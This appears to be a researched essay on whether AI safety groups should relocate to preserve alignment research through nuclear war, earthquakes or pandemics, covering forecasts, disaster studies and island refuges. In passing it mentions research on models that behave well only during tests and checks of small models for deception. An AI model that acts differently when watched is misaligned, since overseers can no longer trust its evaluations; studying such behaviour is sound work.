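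Defining a setback as at least 100 years is also too strict for assessing relocation. A commenter suggested that even ten years could force people to go through much of the dangerous period again, and thought that shorter setbacks were more likely. An interruption of ten to thirty years suits relocation best, because a researcher who was 30 when it began could still be working at the end. But engineers would survive such an interruption too, along with many of their computers, so capabilities research would lose less ground than in a longer one. Supporters of relocation would like a long delay, but fewer experts would live to the end of it.

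### Would old alignment research apply to new systems?

Some of the research would probably still matter. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements of which behaviour looked better. About five years later, companies were using essentially the same method to train chatbots, which are very different systems. But much of MIRI's early theory concerned idealised agents with explicit goals, and researchers still disagree about how far it applies to language models, which learn their behaviour from text.

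Which findings still applied after a catastrophe would depend on how people rebuilt. If they worked from surviving textbooks and papers, they would probably build neural networks like today's, and findings about how such systems fail might still hold decades later. If they had few chips, they might look for designs that needed less computing, and a detailed study of one company's model from 2026 would be of little use to them. More general findings should stay useful for longer. Examples include a proof that a certain kind of safeguard cannot work, or an account of how a model learned to behave well only during tests.

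Later developers might also work out much of this themselves. A commenter on the Forum post observed that many alignment methods closely resemble the methods used to make models capable. People who rediscovered how to build advanced AI would quite likely rediscover the alignment methods too. On this view, the research most worth saving is what developers would not discover while building a working product, which probably includes a good deal of theory and many records of failure.

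One commenter expected survivors to try hard to recover the lost civilisation's technical knowledge, because anyone who knew which inventions were coming could become very rich. Those efforts would also speed up capabilities research, possibly more than safety research. The effect on safety may depend mostly on how much alignment knowledge survives compared with knowledge of how to build AI. One participant at first thought that losing only the alignment knowledge would be worse than losing both, but then wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be better after all, because it would make meaningful alignment work easier the second time.

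Tacit skill is harder to preserve than papers. Alignment researchers learn from experience which training methods work, why certain experiments failed, and how to tell a worrying result from a fault in the code. Few people have this knowledge, and they mostly pass it on by working with newcomers. Farming and carpentry skills, by contrast, are so widespread that some people who have them would survive almost any catastrophe.

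Evidence from mathematics suggests that personal teaching matters even in a field that needs little equipment. Ganguli and Waldinger cite research on Nazi Germany showing that doctoral students had worse careers if their departments had lost leading mathematicians. The students still had books and journals. The emigration of Soviet scientists after 1991 also harmed the careers of doctoral students who stayed in Russia. This is the best reason to save researchers as well as papers, especially researchers who teach, and to make sure that they have students.

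### What work would remain possible?

Theorists could continue more of their work than other researchers. A small group with food, paper and a library could keep looking for proofs about how an AI system would behave under given conditions. But they could not check their ideas against real systems, so their theories could easily go wrong without anyone noticing. They would also have much less time for research. If people in a haven spent most of the day growing food and repairing pumps, a group of ten might produce the work of two or three full-time mathematicians.

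Experimental researchers would lose more, because they depend on rented processors and steady electricity. Most of them reach the leading models over the internet, through servers that the companies control, so they would lose access at once if the network failed or the companies closed.

Electricity might fail first. The war had damaged 40% of Ukraine's energy system by January 2023, according to a report that Ganguli and Waldinger cite. A data centre can run on diesel generators, but only as long as somebody delivers fuel. In a country at war, hospitals and the army would get fuel first, and the government might take over whatever computing remained.

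Researchers could do more than pencil-and-paper theory if they had saved some of the models that some companies publish for anyone to download. The smaller ones run on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, which draws several hundred watts, about as much as a few solar panels supply in full sun. Researchers could examine the models' internal workings, retrain them on small tasks and look for signs of deception. They could still learn much this way, but the results might not hold for larger systems, because some behaviour appears only in the most capable models. The equipment would also fail within years, and nobody would be making spare parts.

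Policy researchers would have to wait for a government able to do something about AI. Their knowledge might become valuable again during reconstruction, when surviving states decided who could own chip factories and large data centres. Until then they would be more useful doing other work, which many would probably have to do anyway.

How much research could continue therefore depends on whether an industrial economy survives somewhere. If San Francisco and London were lost but Australia or Singapore still had power, data centres and trade, researchers who were already there could continue theoretical work and a fair amount of experimental work. If no industrial economy survived, a few people could still do theoretical work for as long as others supplied them with food.

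### What past disasters did to science

There are no studies of AI safety research after a disaster, but economists have studied how wars and laboratory accidents affected other sciences. They have generally found that losing people does more lasting damage than losing buildings, with an important exception for equipment that nobody can buy.

The best-known study, Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), covers universities in Germany and Austria. Successful departments attract both good scientists and good facilities, so it is hard to tell which makes them productive. Waldinger got round this by using two shocks from outside the universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost people, some lost facilities, and some lost little of either, so Waldinger could compare what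 happened to their research.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments typically differ) in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the reduction did not last. Ganguli and Waldinger report in a later review that bomb damage had reduced output by about 5% in 1950 and that most of the effect had gone by 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments slightly outperformed the others, probably because they had rebuilt with newer facilities. Universities that had lost more Jewish scientists had not recovered after half a century.

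An AI safety organisation could reasonably conclude that its people matter more than its office. But the study is weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because the bombed universities recovered in countries that were rebuilding quickly, with governments that paid professors and foreign suppliers that sold equipment. Many of the dismissed scientists were also lost only to their departments, since they emigrated and did important work elsewhere. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to move researchers out of danger, provided they have a working university to go to.

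Research now also depends much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1940s. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about 100 fires, floods, crimes and other unexpected events that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. They excluded events that caused casualties, to isolate the effect of physical losses. Their sample had 488 laboratory heads. Half had suffered a loss, and each of these was matched with a similar scientist elsewhere who had not.

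The affected scientists published 16% less on average and had not recovered 20 years later. Those who lost equipment they could buy again were set back for two years at most, but the damage was lasting for those who lost things they had made or collected themselves. After a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one scientist said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists in older laboratories often recovered by moving to new topics, perhaps because the equipment they lost was already going out of date.

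Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the difference from Waldinger's result partly by their focus on individuals. A department can hire new people, but a scientist cannot replace 14 years of lost work. For AI safety, rented processors are like equipment that a laboratory can buy again, as long as someone still offers them. Test programs, data and specially trained models are more like the genetic strains, except that copying them costs almost nothing. A group that keeps copies elsewhere can avoid much of the lasting damage the biologists suffered. However, it cannot copy a leading company's model, and research that depends on such a model would end if the model disappeared.

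Ukraine shows how an ongoing modern war affects researchers. De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach (2023), in *The Effects of War on Ukrainian Research*, surveyed 2,559 scientists between September and December 2022 and weighted the answers to match the country's scientific population. They estimated that 18.5% of scientists had left Ukraine and that 17.6%, at home or abroad, had left academia or stopped doing research. The average scientist's research time had fallen from 13 hours a week to about 10.

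Of the scientists who stayed, 23.5% had lost access to important research inputs, and 20.8% could no longer reach their institute in its original location. One physicist reported that blackouts and bombing had almost completely stopped complicated experiments. Others said they wrote papers to escape from what was happening around them. These accounts are consistent with theory being easier to continue than experiments, though the survey did not measure how much better theorists had coped.

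Scientists who left Ukraine were 17% more likely to give up academia or research than those who stayed. When surveyed, only about 14% of those who left had a long-term contract at an academic institution abroad. Over 75% were working with scientists at their host institution, and most reported learning new ideas or methods, but they had less contact with their Ukrainian colleagues than before. An evacuated research group could face the same difficulties, and arranging salaries and a host institution before leaving would help it a great deal.

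Scientists in the worst danger were probably the least likely to answer the survey, so the real losses may have been larger. The survey also covers less than one year of the war.

Ganguli and Waldinger used publication records instead, and found that scientists in Ukraine published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. The war had damaged 22 of the top 100 universities, but output there fell no more than at the undamaged ones. Of 535 leading scientists, 5.4% had published with a foreign affiliation. That is far below the emigration rate in the survey, partly because publication is slow and many emigrants kept their Ukrainian posts. The slowness of publication also makes the result about damaged universities provisional, since a laboratory destroyed in March 2022 could still have published papers that year from work it did in 2021.

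Even allowing for the underestimates, Ukrainian science held up better than one might expect during a full-scale invasion. But it had a functioning government, neighbours that admitted millions of refugees, and help from universities around the world. By June 2022 one volunteer database listed over 2,600 opportunities for Ukrainian academics and students abroad. After a global catastrophe, the countries that might have helped would have emergencies of their own.

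Money can also keep scientists in research during a long crisis. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros paid small grants to nearly 30,000 scientists, and research cited by Ganguli and Waldinger found that the grants led recipients to stay in science. For an AI safety group, a reserve that could pay its staff for two years might preserve more research than a second office, but only where banks and shops still worked.

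### Does the argument give people a reason to want a disaster?

Some people think a catastrophe would improve humanity's chances with AI by delaying capabilities research. If they are right, they seem to have a reason to welcome one, and even to cause one. Readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum raised this worry as soon as others suggested a setback might help. Supporters of relocation should have an answer to this fair objection.

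A global catastrophe would be a terrible harm in itself, killing millions or billions of people and ruining the lives of many survivors. Most people's moral views forbid killing on that scale for a speculative benefit to later generations. Someone who judged acts only by their expected results would still have to weigh certain and enormous suffering against a gain that depends on several guesses about recovery, research and the difficulty of alignment.

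The gain may not exist in any case. A damaged world could easily handle AI worse than the present one. Its governments might be more authoritarian and less cooperative, and its people poorer and more willing to take risks for growth. Dangerous technologies might outlast the institutions that had kept them in check. The Forum post on recovery argues that society is now on course to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, so a second attempt would probably be more dangerous. In one of its illustrations, the existential risk from AI is 5% the first time and 20% the second.

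A catastrophe might instead lower the risk from AI, if survivors remembered it and built more cautious institutions. The same author doubts this, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 did not seem to leave the world better prepared for Covid-19. But a commenter thought that experience of earlier pandemics had probably helped, for instance with the rapid development of vaccines. Neither offered much evidence. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would raise or lower the eventual risk from AI, and that uncertainty is a strong reason not to treat disaster as a solution.

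The case for preserving research doesn't depend on this optimism. A hospital can prepare for an earthquake without believing that the earthquake would be good for the city. Similarly, an AI safety organisation can believe that a nuclear war would be a disaster for its own cause as well as for everyone else, and still want some of its researchers to survive one. Organisations would be wise to make the case this way, and to refuse help from anyone who seems to be looking forward to the war.

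## How likely is a catastrophe that moving would protect against?

A catastrophe that moving would protect against is unlikely in any one year. Nuclear experts' estimates suggest a roughly 0.25% chance each year that nuclear weapons kill ten million people, and many wars of that kind would leave San Francisco and London untouched. A damaging earthquake in the Bay Area is much more likely, but it would threaten offices more than lives. Annual risks add up, so the case for moving also depends on how many years remain before somebody builds dangerous AI.

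### The forecast of March 2022

About two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight forecasters estimated the danger of staying in London. Five of them belonged to Samotsvety, a group that had won forecasting competitions, and they wanted to help individuals and organisations decide whether to leave major cities. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin (2022), in *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts*, put a resident's chance of dying in a nuclear explosion during the following month at 24 micromorts, or 24 in a million. That figure is the product of four estimates:

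*0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.000024*

Forecasters put the chance that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO would kill at least one person within the month at 0.067%, or about 0.8% a year. The researcher Luisa Rodríguez had earlier estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia at 0.38% a year. The forecasters thought her figure too high for ordinary times since the Cold War, but they raised their own because of the fighting in Ukraine.

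If there was a nuclear exchange, they put the chance that a weapon would hit central London at 0.18. They thought Russia was more likely to use a small weapon on a military target while still talking to Washington, and that both sides would have chances to stop at each step. Striking London would also risk nuclear retaliation from Britain.

The 0.25 is the assumed chance that a well-informed resident would still be in the city when the attack came, having missed the warning signs, decided to stay or failed to get out. The 0.78 is the share of people still in the city whom the attack would kill.

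A risk of 24 micromorts takes about ten hours off the life expectancy of a person with 50 years left to live. Sempere and colleagues judged that most people would lose more than that in work and trouble by leaving, so they did not recommend it. For San Francisco and most other big cities without military bases, they put the risk at 12 to 16 micromorts a month. If that risk had lasted, a Berkeley organisation with 50 staff could have expected to lose one of them to nuclear war every 100 to 140 years. They expected the crisis to ease, so the ordinary risk was presumably lower.

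For an organisation that mainly wants to keep working, the relevant figure is the product of only the first two numbers, because a bomb on London would destroy its office and scatter its staff even if they had all escaped. On these figures, the chance of such a bomb was about 0.012% a month, or 1 in 8,300. The risk to an individual depends heavily on the assumption about escape. Somebody who would never leave faced about 94 micromorts a month instead of 24.

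The forecasters' answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a factor of about a million. They dropped the highest and lowest and combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies forecasts together instead of adding them up. A single very low forecast can greatly lower this kind of average, and including the two extremes reduces the result from 24 micromorts to 3.1. An ordinary average gives most weight to the highest forecasts, and the published ranges imply that it would be between 26 and 53 micromorts.

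The ordinary average is probably the better guide for deciding whether to move, because it is the expected risk if each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Even at 53 micromorts, each month in London reduces life expectancy by slightly less than a day.

### The October 2022 update

By October, Russia had annexed more of Ukraine and begun calling up reservists. In a new forecast, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%. If it did, the group estimated a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month and, if it spread, a 14% chance of a strike on London within another month. Multiplying these gives about a 0.02% chance of a strike on London, nearly double the March figure. Allowing up to a year for each step raised the estimate to 0.36%.

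One forecaster put the chance of Russian nuclear use within a month at 0.1%, and another put it at 27%. One-month estimates of the chance that a weapon would hit London, once the conflict had spread to NATO, ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%. The group also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October alone, at 0.066%. This was about three times the result of multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, although it covered a shorter period and should have been smaller. Sempere considered a threefold discrepancy fairly normal for events this unlikely.

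Samotsvety estimated the loss from staying in London for one to three months at 2 to 300 hours of life. It still guessed that most readers would lose more by leaving, but thought the decision was closer than in March. It recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Russia did not, which is weak evidence that the forecast was too high, because Samotsvety had put the chance of no nuclear use within a year at 84%.

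### Scoblic's critique

Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher, gave the most detailed criticism of the March forecast later that month. He had worked in the US Senate on the approval of New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. He thought conventional fighting would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange, so he first estimated a 5% chance that Russia and NATO would fight a conventional war within a year, with at least 100 soldiers killed. He gave a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying the two gives a 1.25% chance of a nuclear exchange per year, or about 0.10% per month.

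| Estimate | Sempere and colleagues | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| Strike on London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Informed residents fail to escape | 25% | 70% |
| Share of those remaining who die | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

The widest gap concerns escalation. Scoblic thought an 18% chance that a nuclear war would reach London was far too low. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on administrative and political centres, and London is one. He also cited a former head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

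He was nearly as doubtful about evacuation. He thought that by the time London was in danger, Russia and NATO would already be using nuclear weapons elsewhere in Europe, and a great many Londoners would be trying to leave at once. He also questioned the forecasters' claim that the world had become safer since the Cold War. They had cited the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it dates from 1963, and several arms control treaties had collapsed in recent years.

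Scoblic called his forecast an order of magnitude higher than Samotsvety's, and his 370 micromorts was about 15 times the group's 24. In October, Samotsvety quoted him as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. Combined with his 65% chance that an exchange would hit London, this implied a monthly chance of about 3.2% that a weapon would hit the city, some 270 times the group's March figure.

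The quotation was a mistake, because the 5% was his estimate for a conventional war within a year. His monthly figure for a nuclear exchange was 0.10%, which implies about a 0.07% chance of a strike on London. That is between five and six times the group's March figure. The rest of the fifteenfold difference comes from his pessimism about escape.

A factor of 15 could still change the decision. At 370 micromorts, each month in London shortens life expectancy by almost a week, and a temporary move no longer looks obviously wasteful. But Scoblic's reasoning also supports waiting. If conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, the risk is lower before it starts, and he accepted that residents might reasonably stay until then.

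Sempere and Yagudin replied in the comments on Scoblic's post that their readers were much more likely than other Londoners to leave in time, which accounted for about a threefold difference. They also argued that Rodríguez's 0.38% should be 0.13%, because they preferred the geometric mean of odds to the ordinary average she had used. On escalation, they suggested that somebody with no relevant knowledge might give equal chances to four outcomes: an accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to cities such as London. That would put the chance of escalation to cities at 25% rather than 50%. Scoblic answered, correctly, that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, but his own 65% has no firmer basis.

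His doubts about evacuation apply more strongly to organisations than to individuals. One person with a car and a friend to stay with in Wales may well leave early, but an employer needs dozens of people, many with partners and children, to decide to leave within the same few days.

### Later estimates and how far to trust them

Other forecasts from 2022 fall in a similar range. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reported that the forecasting site's professional forecasters gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year. The March forecast implies a 0.14% chance of a strike on London over a full year, and Scoblic's figures imply about 0.8% a year. A full-scale war would probably include a strike on London, though the two events are not quite the same.

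For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. Spread evenly over about 20 years, the experts' answer is 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05%.

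These figures cannot simply replace the London forecast, because the event might not strike any research hub. The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The interactive summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* attributes 26% of the total to Russia and NATO, the largest share, so China and the United States can account for no more than another 26%. At most about half the risk therefore comes from the two conflicts most likely to bring nuclear weapons to San Francisco or London, though a Korean war could also reach California. The survey's definition also excludes some relevant cases, such as a single bomb destroying central London, which would probably kill far fewer than ten million people.

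The risk can also change a lot from year to year, which an even yearly rate doesn't show. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. An organisation would therefore face most of its risk in a few bad years, some of which it might recognise at the time.

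Nobody has enough results from past forecasts to measure how accurately experts predict nuclear attacks. Williams and colleagues describe a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median chance of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack took place, but events with a 20% chance usually don't happen, so this result doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, studied this disagreement by holding three workshops in 2024 with 36 experts from various fields, including skilled forecasters. Participants were given imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one level to the next, ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. In one crisis involving China, the highest and lowest estimates for that last level differed by a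 factor of 10²⁰. Nuclear specialists were no more pessimistic overall than the forecasters, so asking only specialists would not resolve the disagreement.

In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought that a nuclear war would be more likely to stop at an early level than to go further. This supports Sempere and colleagues' view of escalation over Scoblic's, but it is only a count of opinions. On average, each participant put 70% to 75% of the probability of an all-out war on just one of 16 paths to it. But for every crisis, the participants chose at least five different paths between them, so most must have been overconfident about how such a war would come about.

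The estimates still have some use. Many of the largest disagreements are about chances so small that nobody would act on them, and the gap between Scoblic and the March forecasters is modest by comparison. But an organisation should not choose a plan that makes sense at 50 micromorts a month but not at 24. Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for over 15 years, was even more sceptical. Scoblic quotes him calling the probability of nuclear use "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude".

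### Nuclear risk since the end of New START

Sempere and Yagudin mentioned the renewal of New START as a reason for optimism in their reply to Scoblic. The treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

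The United States and Russia could both add warheads fairly quickly. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers to the maximum, but considers this highly unlikely. The United States could put weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. The paper also raises concerns about the loss of inspections and data exchanges, because military planners who know less about the other side tend to assume the worst.

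*From Treaty to Uncertainty* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that the treaty had lost its practical value by 2023, when Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges. The experts surveyed in 2024 knew about the suspension, and their 5% estimate presumably reflects it. They did not know that the treaty would lapse without a replacement, so the estimate may be a little low for today.

Diplomacy has done little since. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin's spokesman said both countries saw a need for talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). They also agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021. By December the two countries had not begun negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*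 (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but agreed no limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) described the wars in Ukraine and Iran as still unresolved. Most participants in the 2024 survey did not think summits between adversaries would change the risk.

Extra warheads make little difference to what a full-scale war would do to London and San Francisco, because 1,550 were already more than enough to destroy both. The greater danger to those cities is that poorer information makes a war by mistake more likely. Nobody can say how much more likely, so none of this gives a new probability.

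More recent surveys show considerable alarm, but their questions are different. The United Nations collected about 1,300 responses between February and April 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reported that 76% of respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years. The war need not be nuclear, and the UN described its rankings as measures of perception.

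The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 people in late 2025. According to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, 41.2% expected another world war by 2036, but 78.5% expected no use of nuclear weapons in a conflict during those ten years. The remaining 21.5% is not the chance of nuclear use, since someone who thinks the chance is 10% would also expect none. The 2024 survey's 5% remains the more useful figure.

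### Earthquakes and pandemics

Earthquake forecasts rest on much better evidence, because geologists can measure how fast faults move and date past ruptures. The US Geological Survey estimates a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. For Berkeley's Hayward Fault, it estimates a 33% chance, or about 1.3% a year. That is roughly five times the experts' yearly estimate for a nuclear war that kills ten million people.

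Such an earthquake would kill a much smaller share of the population. The Survey's study of a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault estimates about 800 deaths in a region of more than seven million people. The average resident's risk is therefore about 100 micromorts if the earthquake happens, or one to two micromorts a year after accounting for its probability. People who live or work in weak buildings near the fault face a higher risk. The March 2022 forecast put San Francisco's nuclear risk for a single month at about ten times the average resident's yearly earthquake risk. Earthquakes therefore give a Berkeley organisation a good reason to prepare for losing its office, but the risk of death is too low to be a good reason to move its staff.

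In 2021, disease modellers writing for the Center for Global Development put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year, or roughly even odds over 25 years. But AI safety organisations kept working through Covid-19, mostly from home, and a similar pandemic would probably not stop them.

A pandemic would have to be much worse to threaten the research itself. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. Williams and colleagues report that the same tournament's figures for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity were 8% and 4%. Both groups thus considered nuclear war the greater danger, although AI systems that help people design pathogens may have changed that since.

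### How AI timelines change the calculation

Preserving research for a later attempt at AI is useful only if the disaster comes before dangerous AI does. A longer wait gives disasters more time to happen. If the yearly risk is *h* and stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*

The survey's figures for a nuclear war that kills ten million people then give these results:

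| Wait for advanced AI | Experts (0.25% a year) | Superforecasters (0.05% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 24 years | 6% | 1.2% |

Some people at AI companies expect systems that can build their own successors by about 2028, two years from now. More cautious forecasters expect human-level AI around 2050. In an Atlantic Council survey reported by interez.sk, 57.9% of respondents thought human-level AI could exist by 2036.

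The length of the wait has a large effect on the value of preserving research. The earlier illustration put the benefit at about 1 in 22,000 by assuming a 5% chance that a catastrophe comes first, which is plausible only if the wait is long. With two years to go, the chance falls to 0.5% and the benefit to about 1 in 220,000. Both estimates of the benefit are generous, because they count catastrophes that might not stop the American AI companies, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that kills ten million people.

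Most people are unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Somebody who thinks it is equally likely to take two years or 24 should put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before it arrives at about 3%, with over nine-tenths of that coming from the longer wait. So an organisation that expects advanced AI soon can still have some reason to prepare, in case it is wrong, but it has less reason to hurry. If 2028 passes without advanced AI, it can reconsider, having run a risk of about 0.5% in the meantime.

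The calculation treats nuclear war and AI as independent, which they may not be. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI systems already make nuclear war more likely because, in a crisis, they could speed up escalation, overwhelm leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots. If so, the years just before advanced AI could be more dangerous than average, and a short wait would carry more risk than the table shows. But the yearly chance would have to rise to about 3% for two years to carry as much risk as 24 years at the experts' rate. That is more than twice Scoblic's estimate, made in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, for a nuclear exchange of any size between Russia and NATO.

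## Which places are safer, and from what?

Moving to almost any town outside the Bay Area would protect a Berkeley group from an earthquake on the Hayward Fault, and moving to a small town well away from military bases would probably protect it from a bomb on San Francisco. The choice of country matters more in a global catastrophe. Australia does best in most of the research on such events, usually followed by New Zealand. Much of their advantage depends on whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, which scientists still dispute, and on how long either country could keep its machines running without imports.

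### What makes a place safer

In the first hours of a nuclear war, distance from targets matters most. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes. It puts the greatest danger in countries that have nuclear weapons or are in conflict with a country that has them, followed by NATO members and countries under American nuclear protection, such as Japan and Australia. Small towns can be in danger too, because an attacker may aim at missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases as well as cities. Weapons that explode near the ground to destroy silos also spread heavy fallout for hundreds of kilometres downwind.

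Survivors then need food and energy, possibly without any foreign trade. A country that exports food can feed its people with what it used to sell, if it still has fuel for its tractors and lorries.

If soot or volcanic gas blocked the sun, islands would cool less than the middle of a continent, because the sea loses heat slowly. Cooling would also tend to be milder in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and somewhat fewer eruptions. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites a study of polar ice that placed about 60% of 1,850 eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere.

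Jehn and colleagues found that good government, public trust and low inequality helped in every kind of catastrophe they considered, though much of their evidence comes from Covid-19 and a cold period in the sixth century. Closing borders helps mainly in a pandemic and is easiest for islands.

### How Boyd and Wilson compared islands

In 2022, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson tried to identify the island nations most likely to survive years of weak sunlight with their institutions and technology intact. Peer review changed some of the preprint figures given here, but not the main conclusions.

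A study of 38 island nations started with the calories each country produces per person per day. It then reduced that figure by the percentage that climate and crop models predicted for nuclear wars producing 5, 27 or 150 million tonnes of soot. A country passed if it still produced 2,200 calories per person per day, roughly enough for people to keep their weight. Only five passed at 150 million tonnes, the amount some modellers expect from an all-out war between NATO and Russia.

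| Island nation | Calories per person per day, normally | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Boyd and Wilson then compared these five, along with Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines, on 13 indicators covering areas such as food, energy, manufacturing, political stability, education, health security and military spending. Australia had the best average rank, at 2.1, followed by New Zealand at 2.5, Iceland at 2.8 and Indonesia at 4.4.

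This ranking is rough, as Boyd and Wilson acknowledged. It gives every indicator the same weight, so the share of people who use the internet counts as much as the food supply. It also leaves out countries that aren't islands, such as Argentina and Uruguay. The top three's lead over the rest is probably meaningful, but the difference between Australia and New Zealand is too small to be a reason for choosing one over the other.

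Australia did well because it has an enormous food surplus, good infrastructure and strong health security, and produces over three times as much energy as it uses. But it is a military ally of the United States and hosts an American-aligned intelligence station at Pine Gap, which an enemy might attack. It might also have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

New Zealand is a less likely target and scored highest of the eight for political stability, but Boyd and Wilson were much less confident that its economy would survive. It imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. Lorries carry almost all its food, and only 1.2% of its vehicles were electric in 2022. It also imports valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber, electronics and many spare parts, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Without trade, each breakdown could cause others, and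 Boyd and Wilson thought the country might end up with something like an eighteenth-century farming economy. In that case researchers could survive and perhaps do some theoretical work, but their computers would eventually stop working.

Even New Zealand's food supply is less certain than the calorie figures suggest, because most of the surplus is milk products, which depend on grass, cows and fuel. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculated that the country's frost-resistant crops, at current production, could not feed everybody after a nuclear war. Bullough, in *The oligarch's guide to sitting out a nuclear winter*, cites a table from a book by Mark Lynas in which 68% of New Zealanders die within two years of a nuclear war and no Australians do. That death toll is hard to reconcile with 4,000 calories a day, and the difference probably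 comes from assumptions about livestock. Australia has the safer margin on either estimate.

### Islands as refuges from a pandemic

Boyd and Wilson's earlier paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), proposed ranking island nations by how well they could preserve humanity through a catastrophic pandemic, so that governments would know where to prepare. An island that closed its borders in time could wait for a vaccine or for the outbreak to end elsewhere.

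Covid-19 was a mild test of islands as refuges. Boyd and Wilson reported in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* that islands had done relatively well, but that even the best candidates for refuges still had weaknesses. Jehn and colleagues cite later figures of 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had about 167 extra deaths per 100,000. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other countries.

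These comparisons don't prove that being an island caused the difference, since the islands that did best also had capable governments. Ships kept delivering fuel and medicine throughout Covid-19, which might not happen in a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people. Boyd and Wilson later acknowledged that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may not have emphasised trade enough.

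### Why no single ranking works

*No Place to Hide* considers three kinds of catastrophe: a sudden loss of sunlight, a collapse of electricity and other infrastructure across a continent or more, and a severe pandemic. It concludes that no place is safe from all three, partly because a feature that helps in one can harm in another.

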